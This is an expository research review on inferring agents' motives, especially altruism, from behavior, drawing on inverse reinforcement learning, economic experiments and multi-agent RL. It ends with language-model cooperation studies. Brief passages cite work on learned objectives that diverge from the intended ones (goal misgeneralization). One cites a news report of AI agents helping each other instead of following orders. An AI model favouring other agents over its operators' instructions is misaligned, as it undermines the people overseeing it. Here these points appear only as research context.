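Researchers who train an agent know what reward it learned from. Someone who has only a record of the agent's choices must infer its goal from those choices. Economists face the same problem when they study people, as do outsiders who study a system somebody else trained. Collecting more data may not solve it.

### Two agents with the same record

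In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose two agents each play this game repeatedly against their own copy of a program that cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever.

The first agent adds a fraction w of its partner's payoff to its own. If its partner cooperates, it prefers to cooperate when w is above one third, the same threshold as for the agents that counted an estimate of their co-player's return. If its partner defects, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the threshold is again one third. Above that threshold, the agent prefers to cooperate in any single round, whatever its partner does, and the program's threat only adds to that preference.

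The second agent counts only its own payoff and discounts each later round by γ. It gets 3 per round if it always cooperates. If it defects, it gets 4 once and then 1 per round, because the program never forgives it. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3.

Both agents therefore cooperate in every round, so observing more rounds doesn't help tell them apart. Pairing each agent with a program that always defects would, because the first agent keeps cooperating and the second defects. Telling the agents which round is the last would also work, because the second agent then defects in that round while the first still cooperates.

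An agent can also be both patient and concerned about its partner. The same comparison shows that an agent with w below one third cooperates with the program if

$$w \;\geq\; \frac{1-3\gamma}{3-\gamma}$$

The lowest weight on its partner's payoff at which an agent cooperates in every round is one third at γ = 0, zero at γ = 1/3 and about −0.81 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, even an agent that loses 0.8 for every point its partner gains would therefore keep cooperating, because it would lose more by provoking the program than it would gain. Steady cooperation from a patient agent is thus compatible with concern for its partner, indifference or considerable spite.

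### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is usually infinite. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward that is the same for every action makes any behavior optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal behavior unchanged.

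Other ambiguities are less obvious. Suppose a chef in a simulated kitchen gets a reward of 1 for delivering a soup and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. A second reward function gives 0.9 for picking up a soup, −0.1 for each further step of holding it, −1 for putting it down and nothing for delivering it. Any given course of action has the same return under both functions, so no record of the chef's behavior in this kitchen could show whether its motive is to deliver soup or to hold it.

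Potential shaping produces the second reward from the first. It assigns a number φ(s) to each state, here 1 for holding a soup and 0 otherwise, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

Mistakes can reveal how strongly an agent prefers one action to another, so many methods assume that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to

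$$e^{\,\beta\,\times\,\text{value of the action}}$$

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. For this kind of agent, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a policy π. With β = 1 and the time subscripts left out, it is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$$

Here ν(s) is the value of being in state s. The policy fixes only the first term, and each choice of ν gives a different reward.

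The observer also needs to know β. In a single round of the dilemma, cooperating is worth 3w − 1 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. An agent with w = 2/3 and β = 2 cooperates 88 percent of the time, and so does one with w = 1 and β = 1, which gives its partner's payoff more weight but chooses more randomly. The two would behave differently in a game where cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by only 1. The first would cooperate 34 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves for competitive games that an observer can recover both the reward and the noise level only if the observed choices are varied enough and the overall size of the reward is fixed in advance.

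An error about patience can be just as damaging. An observer who believed that γ was 0.2 would conclude from steady cooperation with the unforgiving program that w was at least one seventh, while one who believed that γ was 0.5 could not even rule out spite. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved for single agents that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong under all three standard models of how rewards lead to behavior. This is a worst case, but it is troubling because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and an observer may be unable to work it out later.

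Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring both an agent's reward and its way of making decisions from the same data allows degenerate solutions, and that a preference for simple explanations does not remove them.

Observing an agent under varied conditions can help identify its reward. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that, for agents whose mistakes follow a regular pattern, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by seeing the same reward at work under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. With several agents, changing the partner can serve the same purpose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proved that watching an agent with one fixed partner policy can leave its reward too uncertain to plan with, even with unlimited data. The observer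 learns only how the agent values each action on average against that partner, so if the partner always cooperates, the observer cannot learn how the agent would treat a defector. In the paper's solution, the observer takes the partner's role and chooses policies that draw out informative responses.

### Observing agents in several groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied this idea directly to altruism. They assume that agent i acts on the reward

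$$U_i = r_i + \lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, which depends only on the state and its own action, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of its co-players' own rewards. The paper calls $r_i$ the intrinsic reward, but "own reward" is clearer because $r_i$ isn't an added term like the intrinsic rewards in earlier experiments. The altruism weight $\lambda_i$ is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for one that values the others' average reward as much as its own, and negative for one that gains from their losses. With two players, $\lambda_i$ is the $w$ of the example above.

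The theory assumes that agents make mistakes in the regular way described earlier and that none could do better, allowing for this noise, by changing only its own policy. In this equilibrium, the agent's choices satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i}(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')] - V_i(s)$$

where $\bar r_{-i}(s)$ is the co-players' average own reward in state s, given how they usually act there, and $V_i$ is the value that agent i expects from a state onward. The observer can measure the left side, but has to divide it among several unknowns on the right.

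Even if an observer knows λ, watching one group is not enough to identify everyone's own rewards, because potential shaping can change those rewards without changing any choices, as in the soup example. But the shaping terms depend on what is likely to happen next, which depends on the co-players, so a false reward that fits one group may not fit another.

| What the observer has | What the observer can recover |
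|---|---|
| One group, λ known | Own rewards up to potential shaping |
| One agent in two groups, λ known | That agent's own reward up to an amount that depends on the state, or up to a constant if λ = 0 |
| Every agent in two groups, λ known | All own rewards up to a constant |
| Every agent in two groups, λ unknown | The same, and every λ exactly |

All rows except the first also require the two groups to differ enough, which Villin and Dimitrakakis state as a condition on a matrix's rank. The number of groups can be small. For example, when three agents play in pairs, each agent appears in two of the three possible pairs.

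The last row is the main theorem. Surprisingly, the observer loses nothing when λ is hidden. Suppose the observer overestimates one agent's weight. To predict the same choices, the observer must also get another estimate wrong. Changing the estimate of the agent's own reward might correct the prediction for one group, but the second group has different co-players and would need a different change. Shrinking the estimates of the co-players' rewards would make the predictions of their choices wrong. The rank condition prevents errors in V from compensating for the overestimated weight.

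The result fails if every λ is −1, because adding the same state-dependent amount to everybody's own reward then cancels out of the formula, and no number of groups can reveal it. The proof also assumes that the co-players' rewards vary, because an agent's regard for co-players who never gain or lose anything would not affect its choices.

The rank condition is also stricter than the explanation in the published version of Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), which is that agents must behave in meaningfully different ways across the two groups. In the repeated dilemma, the condition fails for a pair of partners that behave in opposite ways, one always cooperating and the other always defecting, because neither responds to what the agent does. It fails even if each state records both players' last moves. An agent that is itself rewarded 3w for the act of cooperating would behave exactly like one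 that gives weight w to its partner's payoff, so the observer can't tell a liking for cooperating from concern for the partner.

### Kindness built on a wrong estimate

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the approach in random games with three players and 512 states, using four agents with altruism weights drawn from −5 to 5. Their best method first estimates the agents' policies, then searches for rewards under which those policies are close to the best noisy response. Its error in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1, was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same total amount of data from one group.

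A second method, which assumed exact equilibrium, did well even with one group, with an error of 0.059 compared with 0.040 for several groups. Its assumption was true because the simulated agents were in equilibrium. Like the first method, it also started with an expectation of which rewards were likely. When the researchers made that expectation nearly uniform, estimates of the agents' own rewards became no better than guesses. Part of what the methods seemed to recover therefore came from the researchers' assumptions.

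Another experiment used a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two chefs worked at a time. One chef was rewarded for delivering soup, another for cooking it and a third for both. Their altruism weights were between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly hostile. The researchers inferred the chefs' own rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner and chose how much weight it gave the other chef's inferred reward, from −8 to 8.

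The remaining chef did almost as well with an AI partner that used rewards inferred from all three pairs as with one that knew the true rewards. An existing method, which learned from one pair, was much less reliable. As the researchers raised the AI's intended altruism, the chef's results did not improve and sometimes got worse. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that models tuned to "be kind" may behave adversarially.

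Some arithmetic shows one way this can happen. Suppose both chefs have a weight of −0.25 and the observer mistakes their full motives for their own rewards. The estimate for chef 1 is then $r_1 - 0.25\,r_2$, and the estimate for chef 2 is $r_2 - 0.25\,r_1$. An AI that takes chef 1's place and gives chef 2's estimate a weight of 0.2 will maximize

$$(r_1 - 0.25\,r_2) + 0.2\,(r_2 - 0.25\,r_1) = 0.95\,r_1 - 0.05\,r_2$$

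The designer intended mild kindness, but the result was mild hostility. This mixture would favor chef 2 again at any weight above 0.25, so other errors in the estimates probably caused the failures at higher weights.

### When the agent does not fit the model

In all these tests, the simulated agents followed the altruism formula and played the noisy equilibrium. The tests therefore show that the methods can recover a weight when one exists, but not how the methods perform on other kinds of agents.

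The best method tolerates some departure from the equilibrium assumption. Villin and Dimitrakakis also treat the equilibrium as unique for given rewards, which is true only with enough noise. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, with β at 4, two selfish agents can be in equilibrium when both hunt 98 percent of the time or when both hunt 2 percent of the time. The proof does not need uniqueness, because it starts from observed choices, but using an inferred weight to predict what agents will do in a new game does require it.

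The formula also assumes that agents know one another's own rewards. An agent that wanted to help but misjudged what its partner valued would look indifferent or hostile. Its behavior depends on its beliefs as well as its motives, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that no method of inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behavior, looks for a reward that is compatible with an agent's actions, given a model of what the agent expects others to do, but does not present it as the true one.

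The most serious assumption for the experiments in earlier sections is that an agent's weight is the same for every partner. Conditional cooperators violate this assumption. For example, an agent that usually copies its partner's last move might cooperate 95 percent of the time with a partner that always cooperates and 5 percent of the time with one that always defects. If the observer knows the payoffs and fits a single weight, the model predicts the same rate of cooperation with both partners, because cooperating is worth 3w − 1 more than defecting in either case. With equal amounts of data from each partner, the best fit is w = 1/3, which gives a 50 percent rate of cooperation. The observer would report that the agent has a moderate regard for everyone, although it almost always cooperates with one partner and almost always defects against the other.

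A method that infers motives from behavior can fit the data perfectly and still mislead if the observer doesn't know the agent's own rewards and each state records the partner's last move. The method can assign the agent one reward of its own for cooperating after cooperation and another for defecting after defection. The estimated altruism weight could then be zero, because the agent's own rewards would account for its reciprocity. If the partners respond to the agent's moves, self-interest and patience may also explain the behavior. The observer can't tell from the data alone which of these descriptions to use.

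Giving each agent a separate weight for every partner would describe a conditional cooperator better, but it would undermine the theorem. Observing an agent in a second group helps because the theorem assumes that its weight is the same in both groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that one could relax this assumption, but they do not prove that the weights would still be identifiable.

Altruism can be inferred from a single population's behavior if the model makes stricter assumptions. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) study a very large population that exploits a common resource while a regulator imposes a cost to prevent overuse. An agent's altruism level, from 0 to 1, is how much the agent considers its own effect on the population average. They prove that the regulator can infer both this level and the agents' labor costs from equilibrium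 behavior. But altruism affects behavior only through its product with the strength of the regulator's cost. If agents responded to a cost twice as strong as the regulator believed, the regulator would infer twice the true level of altruism.

### What a recovered weight describes

Even if the model fits and the weight is right, the agent might not use that weight. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's behavioral objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, from an objective that the system represents and uses to choose between options. The paper points out that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective. It perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, yet it contains no goal and compares no options.

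The simulated agents of Villin and Dimitrakakis illustrate the difference. The researchers used a weight to calculate each policy, but the policy only gives the probability of every action in every state. An agent can follow it without looking up the weight or working out how its co-player is doing. The recovered weight correctly describes how the researchers made the policy and summarizes thousands of probabilities in one number. But it does not establish a prosocial motive, which would have to operate inside the agent.

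The difference matters when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or red things, and nobody can tell which until it is tested in a maze with blue doors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares this kind of failure to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, because in both cases several objectives fit everything seen so far. Similarly, an agent in the dilemma with an inferred weight of one half might be calculating its partner's payoff, or it might have learned to press whichever button used to help. If the experimenters swapped the buttons and told the agent, only an agent that calculates its partner's payoff would have a reason to press the other one.

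## Which ablations and controls can tell the explanations apart?

Swapping an agent's buttons changes only one part of its situation. Researchers can make such changes more thoroughly with trained agents than with people, because they can copy a network and alter any of its inputs. Economists have developed controls for separating motives in human subjects, and most of these would also work on agents.

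### Before training or after it

An ablation removes or alters one component of a system to see what depends on it. Researchers can train one agent with a component and another without it, then compare the two to see what learning needed. They can also remove an input or an internal feature from a trained agent, with further learning turned off, to see what its current behavior depends on. The results may differ because an agent may need a component only while learning, as a child may need training wheels only while learning to ride a bicycle.

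Most ablations so far have tested what agents need while they are learning to cooperate. Weis and colleagues found that agents learned to defect if told who their co-players were. Uncertainty about the co-player therefore helped cooperation to develop, but a trained agent may no longer be inferring who its co-player is. These agents choose each move from the full record of the game, so an experimenter could check by pausing a game between two cooperating agents after round 50 and replacing the record with one from a game against a player that always cooperates. An agent that still uses the record should start to defect, since it learned in training to exploit such players, while an agent that cooperates out of habit should continue to cooperate.

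Only a test on the trained agent bears directly on its current aims, and even that can mislead if the network has learned to treat the altered input as a sign of something else. For example, an experimenter might try to hide co-players' rewards from an inequity-averse agent by setting all their reward traces to zero. But the traces were also zero in earlier games when nobody had eaten recently, so the network will act as if that were true again. Substituting traces from another game would be better, because they look normal but carry no information about the current co-players.

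### What else comes with a social reward

A designer who adds a social term to the reward usually changes several things at once. For example, when Hughes and colleagues added an inequity penalty, agents also got more frequent feedback and could see everyone's recent rewards. Delaying the penalty changed its timing but didn't separate the effect of frequent feedback from that of social comparison.

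A matched control would give agents an extra reward with the same timing and typical size but no connection to how their co-players are doing. Hughes and colleagues did not run one, although their training method would have made it easy. Each agent learned from 24 simultaneous copies of the game, so the researchers could have calculated an agent's penalty by comparing that agent with players in a different copy.

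Suppose an agent has a trace of 10, its four co-players have traces of 2, and the weight on being ahead is 0.05, so its penalty is 0.4 per step. If it cleans the river and its co-players' traces rise to 6, the penalty falls to 0.2. In the control, the comparison players are in another game and their traces stay at 2, so cleaning leaves the penalty at 0.4. The agent is still penalized promptly for eating more than usual, but it can't reduce that penalty by helping anyone.

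If groups in the control cleaned as much as before, frequent feedback and a weaker incentive to eat would be enough to explain the cleaning. If they stopped cleaning, the comparison with actual co-players must have mattered for learning. Another group should see the traces without any penalty, to measure the effect of the extra information.

Of the experiments discussed here, the one Mohamed and colleagues ran in Commons Harvest comes closest to a matched control. They added an extra reward based only on an agent's own recent rewards. This reward had no social content but still improved the group's results. However, it added to the agent's reward, while inequity aversion subtracts from it, so the two weren't closely matched in size or timing.

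### Kindness or confusion?

Economists face a similar problem in public-goods experiments, where people can put money into a common fund that benefits everyone in their group. Each person earns most by contributing nothing, yet people typically begin by contributing about half their money and gradually give less. They may contribute because they are kind, because they hope others will contribute in return, or because they don't understand the game.

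Researchers can test the second possibility by changing the groups after every round, so that nobody can build a reputation. Lecture notes from UC San Diego describe an experiment in which 15 people stayed in fixed groups and 20 changed groups each round. Those who changed groups gave more, the opposite of what the strategic explanation predicts. The notes conclude that intentional altruism is the best remaining explanation, but people may also have given by mistake.

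In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) designed an experiment to separate kindness from such mistakes. For ten rounds, 120 students played in groups of five that changed every round. Each student got 60 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to its owner if kept, or half a cent to every group member, including the owner, if contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost its owner half a cent and earned each of the other members half a cent.

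One third of the students played this ordinary game. Another third were paid only according to how their earnings ranked in the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing still lowered a student's rank, but the group could no longer gain from cooperation. The remaining third learned their rank but were paid their ordinary earnings.

| What students learned | What they were paid for | Average contribution | Share giving nothing |
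|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Earnings | 44% | 28% |
| Earnings and rank | Earnings | 23% | 43% |
| Earnings and rank | Rank | 13% | 75% |

Andreoni attributed the giving that remained when subjects were paid by rank to confusion. The two groups that learned their rank differed only in how they were paid, so he attributed the difference in their giving to kindness. The effect of telling subjects their rank could reflect either kindness or confusion. Averaged over the rounds, he classified 43 percent of cooperative choices as kindness, 33 percent as confusion and 23 percent as possibly either.

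Learning their rank cut participants' contributions by about half, although it didn't change anyone's pay. Experiments with agents can similarly confuse the effect of information with the effect of a social reward if only the agents with that reward can see what the others have earned.

Confusion fell from 81 percent of cooperative choices in the first round to 14 percent in the last. Kindness rose to about 60 percent in the middle rounds before falling again, and Andreoni suggested that people gave less later because others had not returned their kindness. The method can mistake kindness for confusion, as it did with one student paid by rank who began giving everything away halfway through to "give others a chance".

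Andreoni also pointed out that mistakes in this game can only look like generosity, because a selfish player should give nothing and nobody can give less. An unskilled agent can also look cooperative in Gathering, but less easily in Cleanup, where cooperating takes some skill.

### Giving to a box

Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, describe a more radical control, which they introduced in 2013. Participants put virtual coins into a box and got an uncertain number back. They were playing a public-goods game with one another but didn't know it, so they had no reason to be kind, fair or reciprocal.

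On average, participants who didn't know about the others behaved much like those who did. In both versions, contributions started at around 40 to 50 percent and fell to about 15 percent by the final round. About 4 percent of participants still contributed everything at the end. An observer might have called these people unconditional altruists in the ordinary game.

The 2022 experiment replaced the hidden groupmates with computer players that put in random amounts between 0 and 20 coins. It also varied how hard it was to learn that giving loses money. With two groupmates and a return of 0.4 per coin, a participant gains 12 coins by giving nothing instead of 20. The groupmates' random choices typically move the payoff up or down by about 3.4 coins, so the gain is easy to notice. With a return of 0.8, the gain is only 4 coins and the variation is about 6.9. With eleven groupmates and a return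 of 0.4, the gain is 12 coins, but the variation is about 8.

| Groupmates | Return per coin | Average input after 16 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.7 | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

After 16 rounds of the harder versions, people were still giving nearly half their coins to a box. They gave less in the longer games because they had more time to learn. An agent could likewise look generous because it has not yet learned to defect, and for much longer if other agents' behavior makes its rewards noisy.

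Researchers who believe in social preferences have replied in several ways. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, argued that evidence from other experiments, different cultures and the brain supports real prosociality over mistakes. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* tested the confusion explanation by telling some participants which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's, and found no significant effect on contributions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, found that people contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers.

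Wang and colleagues had also made participants pass a quiz before playing, and reported that few of them misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024), Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied that 74 percent of participants in one of the two experiments still got another basic question wrong. The question was whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others give, and the correct answer is no.

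Both sides can be partly right. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that equal averages in the box and the ordinary game don't prove that people behaved the same way for the same reason. The larger contributions to humans are also hard to explain by confusion about payoffs alone. But the box experiments show that a contribution in this game is a poor measure of kindness, because people with no chance to be kind can make the same contribution. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) therefore separates information about people's own payoffs from information about what others gave, and attributes the decline in giving mainly to people learning from their own payoffs.

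### Splitting trust and reciprocity from generosity

Simpler games reduce confusion. EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* summarizes James Cox's 2004 results from the trust game and two control games. Senders and receivers in the trust game each began with 10 dollars. In one control, the receiver could not return anything, so the sender had no reason to trust. In the other, the experimenter set the starting amounts to match what players held after the sender's choice in the trust game. The sender made no choice, so the receiver had no favor to return.

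In the trust game, 26 of 32 senders sent some money. In the control where receivers could not return any, 19 of 30 still did. When receivers had no favor to return, 13 of 32 still gave something. Generosity or a wish for fairness can therefore explain much of what looks like trust and reciprocity. But people sent more money when a return was possible, and returned more when the sender had chosen to send.

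The evidence for trust depended on the sample. In an earlier set of data, reported in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000), senders passed on an average of $6.00 when the receiver could return money and $5.81 when the receiver could not, a difference too small to count as evidence of trust. Cox found reciprocity but attributed about two thirds of the money returned to other motives.

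Different people played each of Cox's three games, so some of the variation came from differences between the people. Researchers can avoid this with agents by putting exact copies of one network into all three games. However, while Cox could tell his participants that no money would come back in a control, an agent trained only in the trust game might keep sending money because it can't tell the two games apart.

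### How to run these tests on agents

An agent that keeps helping under new conditions may do so out of concern or out of habit. Training it further under those conditions wouldn't show which, because its behavior would then mostly reflect what the designer wrote into the reward function. To learn about the finished agent's aims, researchers have to stop its training before the test and make sure it already understands what has changed.

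Experimenters could teach the agent what a change means in a setting without other agents. To test behavior in a known last round, for example, they could add a visible countdown to Harvest and let the agent play alone. If it learns to leave apples early on but eats them all as the countdown ends, it has learned what the countdown means. They could then show the countdown in a game with a co-player for the first time. If the agent stops helping near the end, it was probably helping for the sake of later rewards. If it keeps helping, it may care about its co-player, or it may not have applied the lesson to the new game.

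Scripting the co-player's actions removes another selfish reason to help, which is the chance to influence what the co-player does next. The script must ignore what the agent does, because a co-player that has stopped learning can still reward cooperation if its fixed policy is tit-for-tat. The agent must also have had a chance to learn how scripted players behave. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* shows why beliefs about the partner matter. People in the study cooperated more with a human than with a computer, and some said afterwards that they could influence a human's choices but not a computer's, although the computer followed a tit-for-tat strategy in 80 percent of trials. Replacing the human with a computer had therefore removed a person to care about and, for these participants, a partner they thought they could influence.

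Researchers can separate fear of punishment from hope of getting something back by disabling the co-player's fining beam while still letting the co-player help. In *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj made a similar distinction in people by extending the three-game design to a game where the second player can also retaliate.

Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners tests whether their cooperation depends on habits they developed together. The pricing programs discussed earlier mostly stopped charging high prices when matched with programs from other training runs. Villin and Dimitrakakis showed that observing agents in several groups can also reveal how much weight each agent gives to others' rewards, if that weight stays the same with every partner. An agent that stops cooperating with strangers may still care about familiar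 partners, so this test can't rule out all concern for others.

The most useful test is to change who benefits, which extends the earlier idea of keeping the cleaner's co-players away from the apples. In Cleanup, fences could determine whether the cleaner, its co-players, both or neither can reach the new apples. The agent would first have to learn, in other tasks, that fences keep players out. A self-interested cleaner should clean only when it can eat the apples itself, unless it expects something in return from its co-players. A cleaner that aims only to benefit its co-players should clean whenever they can eat. One that cleans from habit should clean in all four versions, even when nobody can reach the apples.

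Researchers can also reverse the effect of an action. In Burton-Chellew and West's public-delight games, each coin a person contributes returns more than one coin to that person, so selfish and prosocial players should both give everything. Many people still hold some back at first, which neither motive easily explains. Researchers could similarly make an agent's cleaning flood its co-players' field and test whether an agent that seemed kind stops cleaning.

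Hiding other agents' rewards tests whether an agent uses that information. If its behavior stays the same, it either has other signs of how its co-players are doing or doesn't respond to their success at all. If it stops helping, the result is also ambiguous, because even an agent that wants to help has to know who needs help.

### Changing what the agent represents

Researchers can also alter the information inside an agent. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes agents designed for this purpose. Each agent first estimates concepts that people can understand, such as where a teammate is, and then chooses an action based on these estimates. An experimenter can replace an estimate with a false one and see whether the action changes. If false estimates about teammates harm the group's performance, the agents were relying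 on those estimates to coordinate.

Grupen and colleagues report that these interventions reliably detected when agents had learned to coordinate in games that didn't require it. They also found evidence that the method can identify lazy agents, which leave the work to others. The agents designed to be easier to inspect played the games as well as ordinary ones.

This is direct evidence of what a finished policy uses, which behavior alone rarely provides, but it doesn't show why the policy uses it. A predator that tracks its partner's position may be trying to help the partner or to reach the prey first. To study concern, the concepts would have to include how well each co-player is doing, separately from the agent's own expected reward. In Cleanup, the experimenter could lower the agent's estimate of its co-players' food supply while leaving its estimates of the waste, its own food and the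 co-players' likely behavior unchanged. If the agent then cleaned more, it would be responding to the co-players' need itself.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) lists memory among the improvements the method still needs, and an agent without memory can't easily represent how a co-player treated it earlier. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines concepts with a method for dividing a team's value among its members, but it deals with cooperative teams, so it doesn't test whether an agent would help when helping went against its own interests.

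### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to an agent's helping in each test if training has stopped, the agent understands the change, and only one explanation applies. "Direct payoff" means that helping immediately benefits the agent itself, as when a cleaner eats the apples it has helped to grow.

| Test | Direct payoff | Failure to learn defection | Fear of punishment | Strategic reciprocity | Built-in social preference | Aim at the other's good |
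|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Continues if the payoff comes in time | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Co-player can't respond | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Co-player can't punish | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Unfamiliar partner | Continues unless they must coordinate | May break down | Depends on the partner | Depends on the partner | Continues if the preference covers strangers | Continues if the aim covers strangers |
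| Agent gets no direct benefit | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Co-player gets no benefit | Continues | Continues | Depends on what gets punished | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Others' rewards hidden | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues if actions are visible | May stop | May stop |
| False estimate of the co-player's welfare | No change | No change | No change | No change | May change | Changes |

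No single row separates all six explanations. For example, continuing to help in a known last round fits four of them, but combining that result with the fence test rules out more. If an agent still helps when it has nothing to gain now or later, and stops when its co-player can't benefit, then neither self-interest nor simple habit explains its behavior well.

The last two columns are nearly the same because training on a built-in preference may or may not have led the agent to aim at benefiting others. An agent trained to raise its co-players' rewards could have learned to recognize when they need food, or it could have learned only to clean the river whenever it sees waste and accessible apples.

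Giving the agent a new way to help could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train the agent alone until it learned that a lever delivers apples to whichever room has a light on, then put a hungry co-player in the lit room and leave the river clean. An agent that had only learned to clean would have no reason to pull the lever. If the agent pulled it for the hungry co-player, but not when the lit room was empty or its occupant had plenty to eat, it would be using something it had learned alone to benefit someone else.

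## Do the same tests work for language-model agents?

Most of the tests in the table above are easier to run on language models than on the agents that played Cleanup and Harvest, but the results are harder to interpret. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read what a lever does instead of learning it by trial and error. Experimenters can announce the last round of a game or introduce a new partner in a single sentence. If they connect the model to tools, such as a command line or a message channel, it can also carry out tasks as an agent.

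Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions, give answers that people approve of and solve problems. They often keep the details of this training private, so outsiders usually can't look up whether a model's reward included a social preference.

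The points in an experiment aren't rewards in the sense used so far. If a prompt gives a model 100 points, those points exist only in the text. They played no part in the model's training, and its network doesn't change during the test. Giving half of them away is a sacrifice only if the model had adopted the points as its goal, and many prompts don't include that instruction.

Human writing is also full of people who share, stay loyal to friends and comfort someone in distress, and a model may help another agent because it is imitating them. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai made a similar point in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, noting that models learn from human data and that humans are "protective by default". A model may also help because it treats a request or its assigned role as an instruction. Imitation and instruction-following are therefore also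 rival explanations.

Imitation explains where a behavior came from, but not how the model produces it now. A model continuing a story about someone in trouble might rely on stock phrases or keep track of what that person needs. Similarly, we can know what reward trained an agent without knowing what goal, if any, the agent has.

### Do models that reason give less?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who would receive 200. In their public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or put them into a fund that doubled the money and split it equally, so a contributor got only 50 of its own points back. The table shows how often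 each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Developer and models | Dilemma, ordinary | Dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

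In every model family, reasoning models cooperated less than non-reasoning models, though the difference was small for Claude. Two models from the same developer may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before choosing. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when it reasoned in 15 steps. The model was the same in both conditions, so the reasoning must have caused the drop.

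They suggest that training with human feedback encourages cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive tendency from earlier programs built to win at poker. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is more speculative. A simpler explanation is that working through the payoffs shows that giving loses points.

That discovery matters only if the model is trying to collect points. The prompts described the payoffs and stated that "preferable strategies" were uncertain, but set no goal. In one trial, GPT-4o listed five steps, the last of which was to ensure its self-interest. Reasoning may therefore have changed how the model interpreted the task, from behaving well to maximizing a score. The result shows that the generous answers were easy to change, but not that the reasoning models had underlying selfish motives.

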